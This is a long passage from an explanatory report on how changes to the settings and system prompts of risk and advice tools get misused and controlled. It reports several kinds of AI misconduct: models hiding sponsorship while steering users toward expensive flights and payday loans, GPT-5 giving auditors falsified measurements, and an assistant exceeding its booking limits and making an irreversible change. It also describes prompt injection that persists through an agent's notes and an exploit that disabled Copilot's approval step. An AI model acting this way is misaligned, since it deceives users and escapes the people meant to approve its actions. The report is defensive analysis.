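Judges may also ignore a tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies judges' resistance to a tool that flags defendants at low or high risk of reoffending. The judge sees only "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a fuller report, for flagged defendants and "NA" for those at moderate risk. An official audit had projected the tool's effects by assuming that every judge would use it. Tampering with a tool's settings does not affect the decisions of staff who ignore it, but they also lose any benefit it offers.

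Rules often make overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it. ICE staff, for example, must write a justification when they depart from their detention tool's recommendation, but not when they agree with it. In the two years to September 2023, they released about 3% of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining. HSToday reports that the inspector general sampled 266 of those releases and found the justification inadequate in 71%. Better justifications would make careless releases easier to catch, but if someone had tampered with the tool, the requirement would add paperwork only for the officers who overrode it.

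People may still rely on a recommendation after a well-argued override. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and evaluation teams can lower its score if they give reasons. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which a team had lowered the score with reasons, but prosecutors still used the original high score to argue against parole.

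## What changes when the setting is a written instruction to a language model?

ICE's detention tool chose from four recommendations, so anyone who saw enough of its output could notice that one had disappeared. An adviser built on a language model writes each recommendation from scratch, and its operator steers it with a system prompt. An edit to that prompt can make one option sound better than the rest without removing any.

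### How a system prompt works as a setting

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it receives. When a patient sends a message to the clinic in the earlier example, the clinic's software puts the system prompt before the message and passes both to the model. The model is trained to treat the system prompt as instructions and to follow them even if the patient asks for something else. The software repeats this for every message, so an edit to the system prompt affects the next patient. Users may not know these instructions exist, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

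A threshold on a scale of 0 to 100 has a lowest and a highest value, and raising it can never add alerts to a fixed set of cases. A written instruction has neither property. For example, someone could add "unless the patient has reported it before" to the clinic's instruction about chest pain. This would downgrade patients whose heart trouble keeps coming back, but it looks like a sensible way to avoid duplicates, and no minimum or maximum value would catch it.

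An instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told flight-booking assistants to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended expensive sponsored flights less often, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended them more often under almost every version of the instruction, and often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. The length of an instruction can also matter. In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), lengthening the description of a chatbot's role to 200 words widely reduced how often it disclosed that it was an AI. Adding an explicit instruction to disclose this worked for some models and types of input, but not for others.

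The operator therefore has to run a new prompt to learn what it does. A bank can check a new alert threshold against last month's stored scores and see exactly which alerts would change, but to check a new prompt it has to run the old cases through the model again, several times each because the answers vary. Estimating a rate near 50% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 runs. A person or another model then has to classify the answers.

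This step can go badly wrong. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment and at first found that models recommended the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, when the original results implied about 65%. The rate was too low because the grading model had used up its output limit on private reasoning and returned no verdicts. A second mistake cut the measured rate of hidden sponsorship to 3%, when the original paper implied about 96%. An operator who made either mistake would have approved a harmful prompt because the test results looked safe.

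The effect of a prompt can also change when nobody edits it. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of Maier and colleagues' trials, while the earlier study's results imply a rate of about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies. An approved baseline for a prompt should therefore record which model version the operator used to test the prompt.

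### The Grok incidents of 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has admitted that someone broke company rules by changing the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot built into X. Grok replies to users in public. It answers general questions and does not score cases, so it is a recommendation system only in a loose sense.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or a photograph taken at a dog show. In the statement, xAI also said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but it did not say who, how or why.

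Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy, and the company fixed the prompt the same day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday (2025) that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and made it appear far more often than intended. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many users would probably have taken the reply for Grok's ordinary answer.

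A short instruction may also have affected answers on subjects its writer did not intend. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to question mainstream narratives in general. xAI did not confirm the connection. The main evidence for the wording is Grok's account of its prompt, and a chatbot can invent such an account.

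xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the software-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It kept the first promise at once, and the prompts were on GitHub by Thursday 15 May. The other two are much harder for outsiders to verify, because in its statement xAI did not describe the new checks or say how it would report on the team's work.

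An earlier incident suggests that publishing the prompt reveals only part of how a company controls its model. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to suppress criticism of Musk and President Trump. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. xAI removed the instruction, but The Decoder reports that Grok's answers remained softer. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The cause could be further training or another hidden control, but it could also be a routine update. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about its other controls too.

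According to the company, the person responsible for the May change was not authorized to make it and did not disclose it, which suggests an insider. The purpose remains unknown. The two incidents also show why requiring a second person to review each change is not enough by itself. In May that rule existed, but someone could still reach the live prompt without following it.

### Experiments with sponsored advice

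Practice Fusion's sponsor paid to influence both when an alert appeared and how it was worded. With a language model, one sentence in the system prompt can influence both. Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid the site a commission. The model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one.

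Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, though the suggestion included no instruction to treat the two groups differently. Rewording the suggestion without changing its meaning made no significant difference.

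In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended sponsors relatively rarely, left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. An operator who wants honest advice would therefore have to test separately for biased recommendations and for disclosure.

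The most worrying results concern payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The system prompt encouraged models to promote named lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", and the user described serious money problems. Nine of ten models promoted the lenders in at least 60% of conversations. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 1% or fewer, which shows that a model can take harm to the user into account even when the operator's instruction encourages promotion.

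Maier and colleagues found similar behaviour in ten models that anyone can download. These models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1%. This defence is easy and effective, but it depends on the user having a reason to ask for a table. An operator could build the same request into its software, although whoever can edit the system prompt might be able to remove it. Maier and colleagues see no comparable remedy for the payday loans, which the ten models promoted in 96% of trials.

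In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people chose, whereas the studies above measure what models write. They asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so random picks would be sponsored about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

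| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

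The second and third rows used the same interface and differed only in the instruction to persuade, which raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. The warning and labels did not reduce that share significantly. Telling the model to hide its intent reduced the sponsor's success by about a third but roughly halved the detection score, a tradeoff that someone who wants a change to last might well accept.

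Complaints would not have exposed the persuasion either. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. The models rarely made outright false claims. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. A reviewer who checked each sentence for accuracy would find little wrong with this advice.

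The book experiment involved small sums, a single session and no professional duty, so the effect on a doctor or fraud analyst could be quite different. *The Illusion of Choice* tested a setting closer to decision support, in which people and AI agents made fictional decisions with known right answers, using an assistant that retrieves documents as evidence. When the researchers corrupted some sources and used the system prompt to make the assistant reframe the evidence, accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. Because they combined the two manipulations, these figures don't measure the effect of the prompt alone.

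### What developers allow operators to instruct

The company that trains a model can teach it to refuse some instructions from operators. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules, mostly against severe harm and illegal acts, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules. Instructions from operators, whom OpenAI calls "developers", come next, and then those from users. Guidelines on matters such as style come last, and context alone can override them.

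Operators have "broad latitude" within the top two levels. For example, a shop may tell the model not to mention competitors unless asked, and to steer the conversation back to its own products. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), even truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other operators to do the same but does not require it, though its separate usage policies also apply to them.

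OpenAI defends this latitude partly by arguing that operators who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. This argument is stronger for a shop than for most recommendation systems. A nurse does not choose the hospital's software, and a patient or a detained migrant has even less say. OpenAI also argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from objectivity "transparent and legible". That is true when users give the instruction themselves, but when it is in a system prompt they cannot see, the departure is legible only to the operator.

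A stricter policy would have drawbacks too. OpenAI does not want to train models to obey only the instructions that match the company's view of what is good for society. A model also has little information about the operator's circumstances. The clinic's seven-word instruction about repeated chest pain might be a dangerous edit or part of a plan in which a cardiac nurse phones those patients every day, and the wording would be the same either way.

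OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities. None of the listed changes narrows what operators may instruct models to do.

Models do not always follow existing rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several of OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering all the rules that apply to text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, using written criteria that people had checked. The conversations were everyday ones, with no attempt to trick the model.

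These percentages do not measure how well a model resists a malicious operator. In one test, the operator tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and the model passes if it obeys the operator. Better compliance with the *Model Spec* therefore partly means better obedience to the system prompt, which helps an intruder who has rewritten the prompt as much as it helps the rightful operator. A harmful instruction also does not have to mention deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. In some tests, the model gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations.

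### Agents that can change their own settings

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example to read web pages, edit files or send messages. Its settings include the system prompt, the documents it consults, the tools it may use and the actions that need a person's approval. *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081), an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how a change to these settings can outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. An attacker might redirect the agent's output, plant hidden instructions that leak data, or switch off the requirement for human approval.

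The entry fits operator settings better than MITRE's older entries on industrial alarms because it explicitly includes the system prompt. The security test of McKinsey's Lilli exposed this kind of weakness.

In these cases, somebody has to get access to the settings. If the agent itself can write to them, an attacker may only need to get it to read some text. For example, the invented bank might use an agent to review suspicious payments. The agent reads emails from customers and keeps working notes, which the software loads along with the system prompt at the start of each session. A fraudster sends an email stating that the bank has verified their account and that future payments need no review. If the agent copies this into its notes, the statement will appear among its standing instructions in every later session, exempting the fraudster's payments from review.

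Security researchers call the first step prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction when it was only supposed to read it. Normally the damage ends with the session. Saving the text makes the damage last and gives the text more authority. Under OpenAI's ranking, an email or web page has no authority, but anything the software loads into the system prompt has the operator's authority.

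Microsoft fixed a vulnerability of this type in GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, in August 2025. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that hostile text in material Copilot was reading could make it edit its own settings file and turn off the requirement for user approval. Copilot could then run commands on the programmer's computer. Copilot is not a recommendation system, but the same sequence could occur in one whose agent can change its settings.

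Under OpenAI's rules, an agent must not modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise it, and it should question suspicious content. In one example, a company's hacked internal wiki contains an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, and the assistant is supposed to stop and ask the user. That instruction is easy to recognise as dangerous, but a note that one customer needs no further review resembles hundreds of legitimate notes.

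Operators have a reason to accept some of this risk, because an agent that can't save anything will repeat mistakes that staff have already corrected. Operators could let the agent propose changes for a person to approve, but that person would need to know where each proposal came from. If the agent writes the change directly, a log that records only who made the change will show the agent, not the fraudster who sent the email.

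## How far can access control limit misuse?

The fraudster's email in the last example worked because the bank's AI agent could write to its own standing instructions, a right it did not need. Access control means deciding which people and programs hold each right, and having the software enforce it.

The standard reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards written for US federal agencies and widely used elsewhere. NIST defines configuration settings broadly enough to include a fraud threshold. The catalogue's latest update, in August 2025, did not change the controls described here. Some of these controls need interpretation. For example, CM-6 tells operators to choose the "most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements". This is clear for a password rule but not for a fraud threshold, because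 a lower threshold flags more payments but may also flag more than staff can review.

NIST is also preparing versions of the catalogue for AI, including one for predictive systems such as fraud screening. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists configuration settings among the components the project will cover. (The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in federal usage.) As of October 2026, the page offered only an outline of the predictive version, so for now operators have to adapt the general controls themselves.

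### Closing the routes to a setting

Strong login checks block the route that the card thieves used. Multi-factor authentication, which US bank regulators advised for control panels after those thefts, requires something besides a password, such as a physical key, so a stolen password is not enough. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can still wait until the employee has logged in, so the software should require a fresh check for each change and show the new value on a separate device. Login checks don't protect interfaces that require no login, like the open endpoints in McKinsey's Lilli.

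Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access their work requires. At the invented bank, database administrators would lose the standing right to edit the threshold, and analysts would lose the right to exempt accounts on their own. NIST's control AC-6 also calls for periodic reviews of access rights, because people keep old rights when their duties change.

An attacker can bypass access controls if even one route is left unguarded. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) scored the defences of five open-source AI projects, then raised some of the scores to the maximum. The overall calculated risk fell, but the worst single risk did not, because the defences against it were still missing. They used a scoring scheme and did not test any attacks, but the same reasoning applies to the bank, where a physical key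 for the control panel does not protect a database that anyone in IT can edit.

Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For a setting, it is useful to separate the rights to view, propose, approve and apply a change. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that run computer networks, which can be allowed to draft a change but not to apply it. Under NIST's control AC-5, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, whoever administers access should not also administer audits.

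Access rights can also expire. If operators can change the threshold only for an hour after each approval, someone who steals an operator's access can change it only during that hour, rather than at any time as with a permanent right.

### A permission table for the bank

In the table below, the team lead runs a group of analysts, and the risk officer works outside the fraud department. The supplier maintains the software. Nobody may approve their own proposal, and the software accepts only the exact value that someone has approved.

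| Setting | Analyst | Team lead | Risk officer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | View | View, propose | View, approve | View, apply |
| Alert cap | None | View, propose | View, approve | View, apply |
| Error costs | None | View, propose | View, approve | View, apply |
| Exemption list | Look up one account, propose | View, approve, apply | View | None |
| Alert routing | View | View, propose | View, approve, apply | None |

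Analysts may view the threshold because they could work it out from the scores on their alerts anyway. They can't browse the exemption list because a fraudster could use it to choose accounts. Making an exemption takes two people instead of three because staff do it every day.

Suppose the team lead proposes raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 and enters a reason. NIST's control CM-4 requires the bank to analyse the security effects before making the change, so the proposal should state that alerts would fall from 2,514 to 772 a day and that missed bad payments would rise from 250 to 346. The risk officer then decides. If the bank's cost figures are right, the change would lose the bank about $9,400 a day, and the officer should refuse it. But an officer who looks only at the saving from fewer reviews may well approve it.

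If the officer approves, the software gives one of the supplier's engineers permission, for one hour, to enter 2.5 and nothing else. It then notifies the team lead and the risk officer that the change is live. A cautious bank might have its own staff enter the value, because an optional part of AC-6 prohibits privileged access by outsiders. NIST does allow an organisation to treat a contractor as equivalent to an employee, but a bank that does this should vet the engineer as it would an employee.

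NIST's two-person rule for changes, CM-5(4), requires two people with the skills to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. The organisation judges whether the change is a good idea earlier, in the CM-3 review. A bank could therefore follow the two-person rule and still install a harmful threshold.

The permission table is itself a setting, and anyone who can edit it can grant themselves every right in it. The bank should therefore give that power to someone who holds none of the four roles, and should also require a second person to approve each edit.

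### An emergency change at night

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a faulty software update adds half a point to every score. With the threshold at 2.0, the system now raises as many alerts as it normally would at 1.5, nearly three times what staff can review. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would cancel the fault exactly, but the risk officer is asleep.

The team lead on duty opens an emergency account, which can change only the threshold. Opening it alerts the risk officer, and the account shuts off automatically at 10 a.m. NIST's control AC-2(2) calls for this automatic shutoff so that ending access does not depend on an administrator remembering to remove it. NIST distinguishes such accounts from rarely used "accounts of last resort", which remain a target because they stay available.

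Closing the account does not restore the old threshold. If the supplier repairs the scores at 6 a.m. on Saturday but the threshold stays at 2.5 until 6 a.m. on Monday, the bank misses about 192 more bad payments than usual. The emergency threshold should expire with the account unless the risk officer renews it. In the later review, the officer checks the supplier's record of the fault and sends analysts any payments that scored between 2.0 and 2.5 after the repair.

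A dishonest team lead could invent an emergency. The harm in this example is limited, because eight hours at 2.5 with normal scores would let through about 32 extra bad payments. A prepared criminal could do much more harm in that time, as the card thieves did. The review deters a dishonest lead only if the lead expects someone to check whether the emergency was real.

NIST has changed its advice on emergencies. An older version of its two-person rule, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require a second approval when public safety needed an immediate response. NIST now asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring one in such situations, which leaves the decision to them. A hospital has a stronger case for an exception than a bank, because a sepsis patient may die while a nurse looks for someone to approve a threshold.

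### Which misuse the permissions stop

The rules in this table restrict an outsider with a stolen login the most. With the team lead's account, the outsider can only propose a threshold, and with the risk officer's, they have nothing to approve. The exemption list is less well protected, because stealing an analyst's login and a team lead's is enough to exempt an account. A single login may also be enough if it belongs to an administrator of the underlying server.

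A dishonest insider acting alone faces the same obstacles, but insiders can look for accomplices. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* states the assumption behind separating duties, that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. If one employee in 100 would misuse a setting, and people's honesty is independent, then both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing in only one case in 10,000. But a team lead who can choose among ten approvers has about a 10% chance that at least one is willing, which raises the risk of collusion to about one in 1,000. NIST suggests rotating the approvers' duties to reduce collusion. Assigning each proposal to an approver at random would work better here, because the team lead could not choose a friend or wait for that friend's shift.

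The table gives less protection against a supplier that acts on behalf of a third party. It stops the supplier's engineer from entering an unapproved threshold, but an update that quietly subtracts half a point from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5, with no setting change for the bank to approve. Practice Fusion's customers had no say in its sponsored alerts either.

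If the organisation is misusing its own system, the people who approve changes may do as they are told. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer wanted the alert caps, so a rule requiring that officer's approval would not have prevented them. Placing the risk officer outside the fraud department helps only if the executives who want fewer alerts do not also control the officer's pay and promotion. An approver from outside the organisation, such as a regulator, would be more independent but could hardly review every change at every bank.

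The software must also enforce the approval, because people can otherwise bypass it, as someone did at xAI. Under NIST's control CM-3(1), automated tools block a change until the designated people have approved it.

### How well two-person checks work in practice

The best measurements of two-person checks come from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it. These measurements are only an indirect guide to how well a second person would protect a threshold, because the second nurse is looking for honest mistakes and the checks happen many times a day. Drug checks are more like approving exemptions, which are also frequent and mostly harmless.

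Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses carried out between about 50% and almost 100% of required checks, depending on the hospital and the study. An earlier review they cite found insufficient evidence that a second check reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies it identified, one found a significant reduction, one did not, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks.

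Even the favourable results are modest. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a 29% reduction, or about one error avoided for every 1,160 doses checked. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those with no second check during drug preparation were not significantly more likely to report frequent errors than those that checked every drug. The survey was small, so it could have missed a large difference, and it relied on the errors that units chose to report.

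The main weakness seems to be that the second check is rarely independent. In one study that Zhao and colleagues discuss, nurses did more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were independent. Others were "primed", with the first nurse indicating what the second should find, and these brought no significant benefit. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called such checks "performative at best". One nurse there saw little reason to repeat the process for an unchanged dose, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

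People may also sign without knowing what their signature covers. At one of the English hospital trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the second signature was supposed to confirm the infusion pump's settings under the trust's policy. The nurses in the discussion group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. In a simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item checked most often.

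Zhao and colleagues attribute missed checks mainly to working conditions, such as heavy workloads, interruptions and a lack of available colleagues. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior. The bank could have the same problems. An analyst recently promoted to team lead may not refuse an exemption that a respected colleague has proposed, and a risk officer with 40 requests waiting may rush to approve them all.

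A better check would require the approver to assess a change independently. For example, the risk officer could estimate the effect of a new threshold from the stored scores before seeing the team lead's estimate. The two would then discuss any large difference. This takes longer than simply approving the change, so the bank would have to reserve it for changes that could do serious harm.

### Keeping an agent away from its own settings

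An AI agent needs stricter limits than an employee, because an outsider may be able to influence it with a single email. The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They advise operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to set constraints that agents cannot override. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Agents should receive credentials that expire when the job is done.

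At the bank, the agent that reviews payments could read the exemption list but not write to it. If it thought a customer deserved an exemption, it would add a proposal to the same queue the analysts use and attach the email that prompted it. The software would store the agent's working notes separately from the system prompt and load them as information, not as instructions. A malicious note might still affect how the agent judges a payment, but it could not create an exemption.

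The agencies also warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted program that a user with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. In their example, an insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The bank can prevent this by checking the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

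The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agents built on the same model may not provide independent checks, because an email that misleads one could mislead them all.

An incident in Australia in August 2026 shows that an agent can do more than its user wanted without any attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The gym's software evidently did not enforce its booking limit against the assistant, though it was not a recommendation system.

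It is still uncertain how well these limits work for agents that can change settings. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data or diagnose faults in computer networks, but much less for agents that change configurations. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the bank's payment reviewer.

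### What slow approval costs

Every extra approval also delays the correction of mistakes. If someone at the bank set the threshold to 2.5 by mistake, each day spent waiting for approval to correct it would cost about $9,400, or about $130,000 over two weeks. NIST suggests automatically highlighting proposals that nobody has decided on within a set time. This helps when approvers have forgotten a proposal, but not when they have too much work to review it.

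A second check is hard to sustain when small changes are frequent. If analysts propose 100 exemptions a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, a team lead needs more than eight hours a day to check them all. The lead will probably start approving them in batches. Staff may also share a login so that one person can both propose and approve changes, or use the emergency account for ordinary work. Nurses make similar compromises, and some told researchers that they deliberately skipped the second check when the risk seemed low or they trusted their colleagues.

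The bank can reduce the pressure by requiring stricter approval only for changes that could do more harm. An exemption for one payment could take effect at once and expire the same day, while a permanent exemption for a whole category would need the risk officer's approval. The team lead could also be allowed to restore the last approved threshold without waiting for anyone. The lead could then correct the mistaken 2.5 within minutes, and someone who stole the lead's login could use this permission only to restore a value the bank had already approved.

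## What can parameter validation catch?

Letting the team lead restore an old threshold carries little risk because someone has already reviewed it. Parameter validation checks new values. The software tests each proposed setting against a set of rules and, if the setting breaks one, rejects it or holds it for review. The rules apply to everyone, so they can stop a manager who is authorized to change the threshold, which access control cannot do. In the examples below, such a manager at the invented bank wants to raise the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 to help an accomplice.

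### Type and range

The simplest checks confirm that a value is present, is a number, and lies between a minimum and a maximum. If the bank's range is 1.0 to 3.0, the software rejects a blank, the word "none", and 25 typed by mistake for 2.5. It accepts the manager's 2.5. It would also accept 3.0, which makes the system miss 84% of bad payments, and 1.0, which produces more than six times as many alerts as staff can review. A range of 1.8 to 2.2 would block the manager's setting but would also stop the bank from responding quickly to a staff shortage or a new kind of fraud.

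Even crude parameter checks would have helped HSBC. In December 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK banks, fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in its money-laundering monitoring between 2010 and 2018. Like the systems at U.S. Bank and TD Bank, HSBC's software applied fixed scenarios. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) describes poor maintenance, not an attack, and criticises no individual.

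By February 2011, 7% of HSBC's customer groups had no thresholds. In 2016, the bank introduced new scenarios and used a statistical method to set about 16,000 thresholds for them in a week. One scenario checked for sudden changes in behaviour, but 5.4 million retail customers would have needed a 500,000% increase in their peak activity to trigger it. Another would not have flagged customers who typically spent £19,322 a month until they spent more than £153 million.

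A sensible maximum would have caught these values. But HSBC later classed its extreme thresholds as a low-risk issue, so its staff might have set the maximum too high. In 2011, an outside reviewer counted more than 2.8 million thresholds at the bank and found it almost impossible to test them all. Software can quickly check millions of values against their ranges, but people still have to choose the ranges.

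The industrial rule described earlier, from MITRE's *Detection of Modify Parameter* (2025), checks for values that are outside the safe operating range or come from unapproved sources. After such a change, it also checks for drift in the plant's recorded measurements. At the bank, the equivalent drift would be the 69% fall in alerts after the threshold rose to 2.5. The rule would never check for that fall, because 2.5 is within the range and comes from an approved source.

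A validation check should also reject extreme values no matter who enters them. MITRE's rule is less strict because it ignores out-of-range values from authorised engineers.

### Consistency between settings

Some values are wrong only in combination with others. The value in TD Bank's monitoring rule for Zelle payments was within any plausible range, but comparing it with the service's 30-day limit would have shown that the rule could almost never apply. The invented bank's software could similarly compare its threshold with the stored error costs. Costs of $10 for a false alarm and $270 for a miss imply a threshold of 2.0, so the software would flag 2.5. The manager could also change a cost to match the new threshold, but would then have to explain two changes.

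The bank could also reject any exemption for a customer it rates as high-risk. HSBC had no such check on its suppression rules, which blocked alerts its monitoring would otherwise have raised. In February 2014, it decided to lift the rules for high-risk customers, but did not do so until October 2015.

This check would have found only part of the problem. HSBC later reviewed 100,000 of the 4.4 million alerts that the rules had suppressed since 2008, including every one about a high-risk customer. As a result, it filed 68 suspicious activity reports, only five of which concerned customers it had rated high-risk. Another concerned a customer it had rated low-risk who was connected to the subject of an Unexplained Wealth Order, a court order to explain where money came from.

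### Small steps and the approved baseline

A step limit restricts the size of each change. If the limit is 0.1, the software rejects a jump from 2.0 to 2.5 but accepts five steps of 0.1 that reach the same value.

| Threshold | Alerts per day | Change from previous step | Bad payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,514 | | 250 |
| 2.1 | 2,008 | −20% | 270 |
| 2.2 | 1,594 | −21% | 290 |
| 2.3 | 1,258 | −21% | 309 |
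| 2.4 | 988 | −21% | 328 |
| 2.5 | 772 | −22% | 346 |

Each step adds only about 20 missed payments a day, and the manager can give a separate reason for each. If the bank also allows no more than one change a week, the last step comes four weeks after the first, which gives colleagues more time to notice. But these limits also slow down good changes. In the earlier example of a faulty update at 2 a.m., the team lead had to raise the threshold by half a point at once, so the emergency account would need permission to exceed the step limit.

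A baseline check closes this gap by measuring the distance from the last formally reviewed value instead of the current one. If the baseline is 2.0 and the permitted distance is 0.2, the software accepts 2.1 and 2.2 but rejects 2.3. To go higher, the manager has to move the baseline. If each quarterly review approves the current value, the baseline rises to 2.2 and then 2.4, and the manager can reach 2.5 after two reviews. Reviewers should therefore compare the threshold with several earlier baselines, not only the latest.

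*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured a similar weakness in checks on an AI maintenance adviser. One model predicts from sensor data how many more cycles a machine can run before it fails. A language model reads the prediction and the relevant manuals, then orders maintenance. The attacker corrupts the sensor data or plants text in the manuals, but does not touch the settings. The results are still useful here because they compare a fixed-range check with one based on history.

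The main test used simulated data from 100 aircraft engines, divided into 10,196 overlapping stretches of sensor readings. The attacker knew the monitor's limits and stayed within them. When those limits were a fixed range, the attacker could make a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance in 52.9% of cases and a failing engine appear safe in 15.1%.

ConfGuard instead uses the physical fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor compares each prediction with the last 30 it accepted, adjusted for the time since, and refers the case to a person if the difference is too large. This reduced the attacker's reach to 4.6% for false alarms and to zero for hidden failures. The monitor also referred 2.7% of untampered cases, below its target of 5%.

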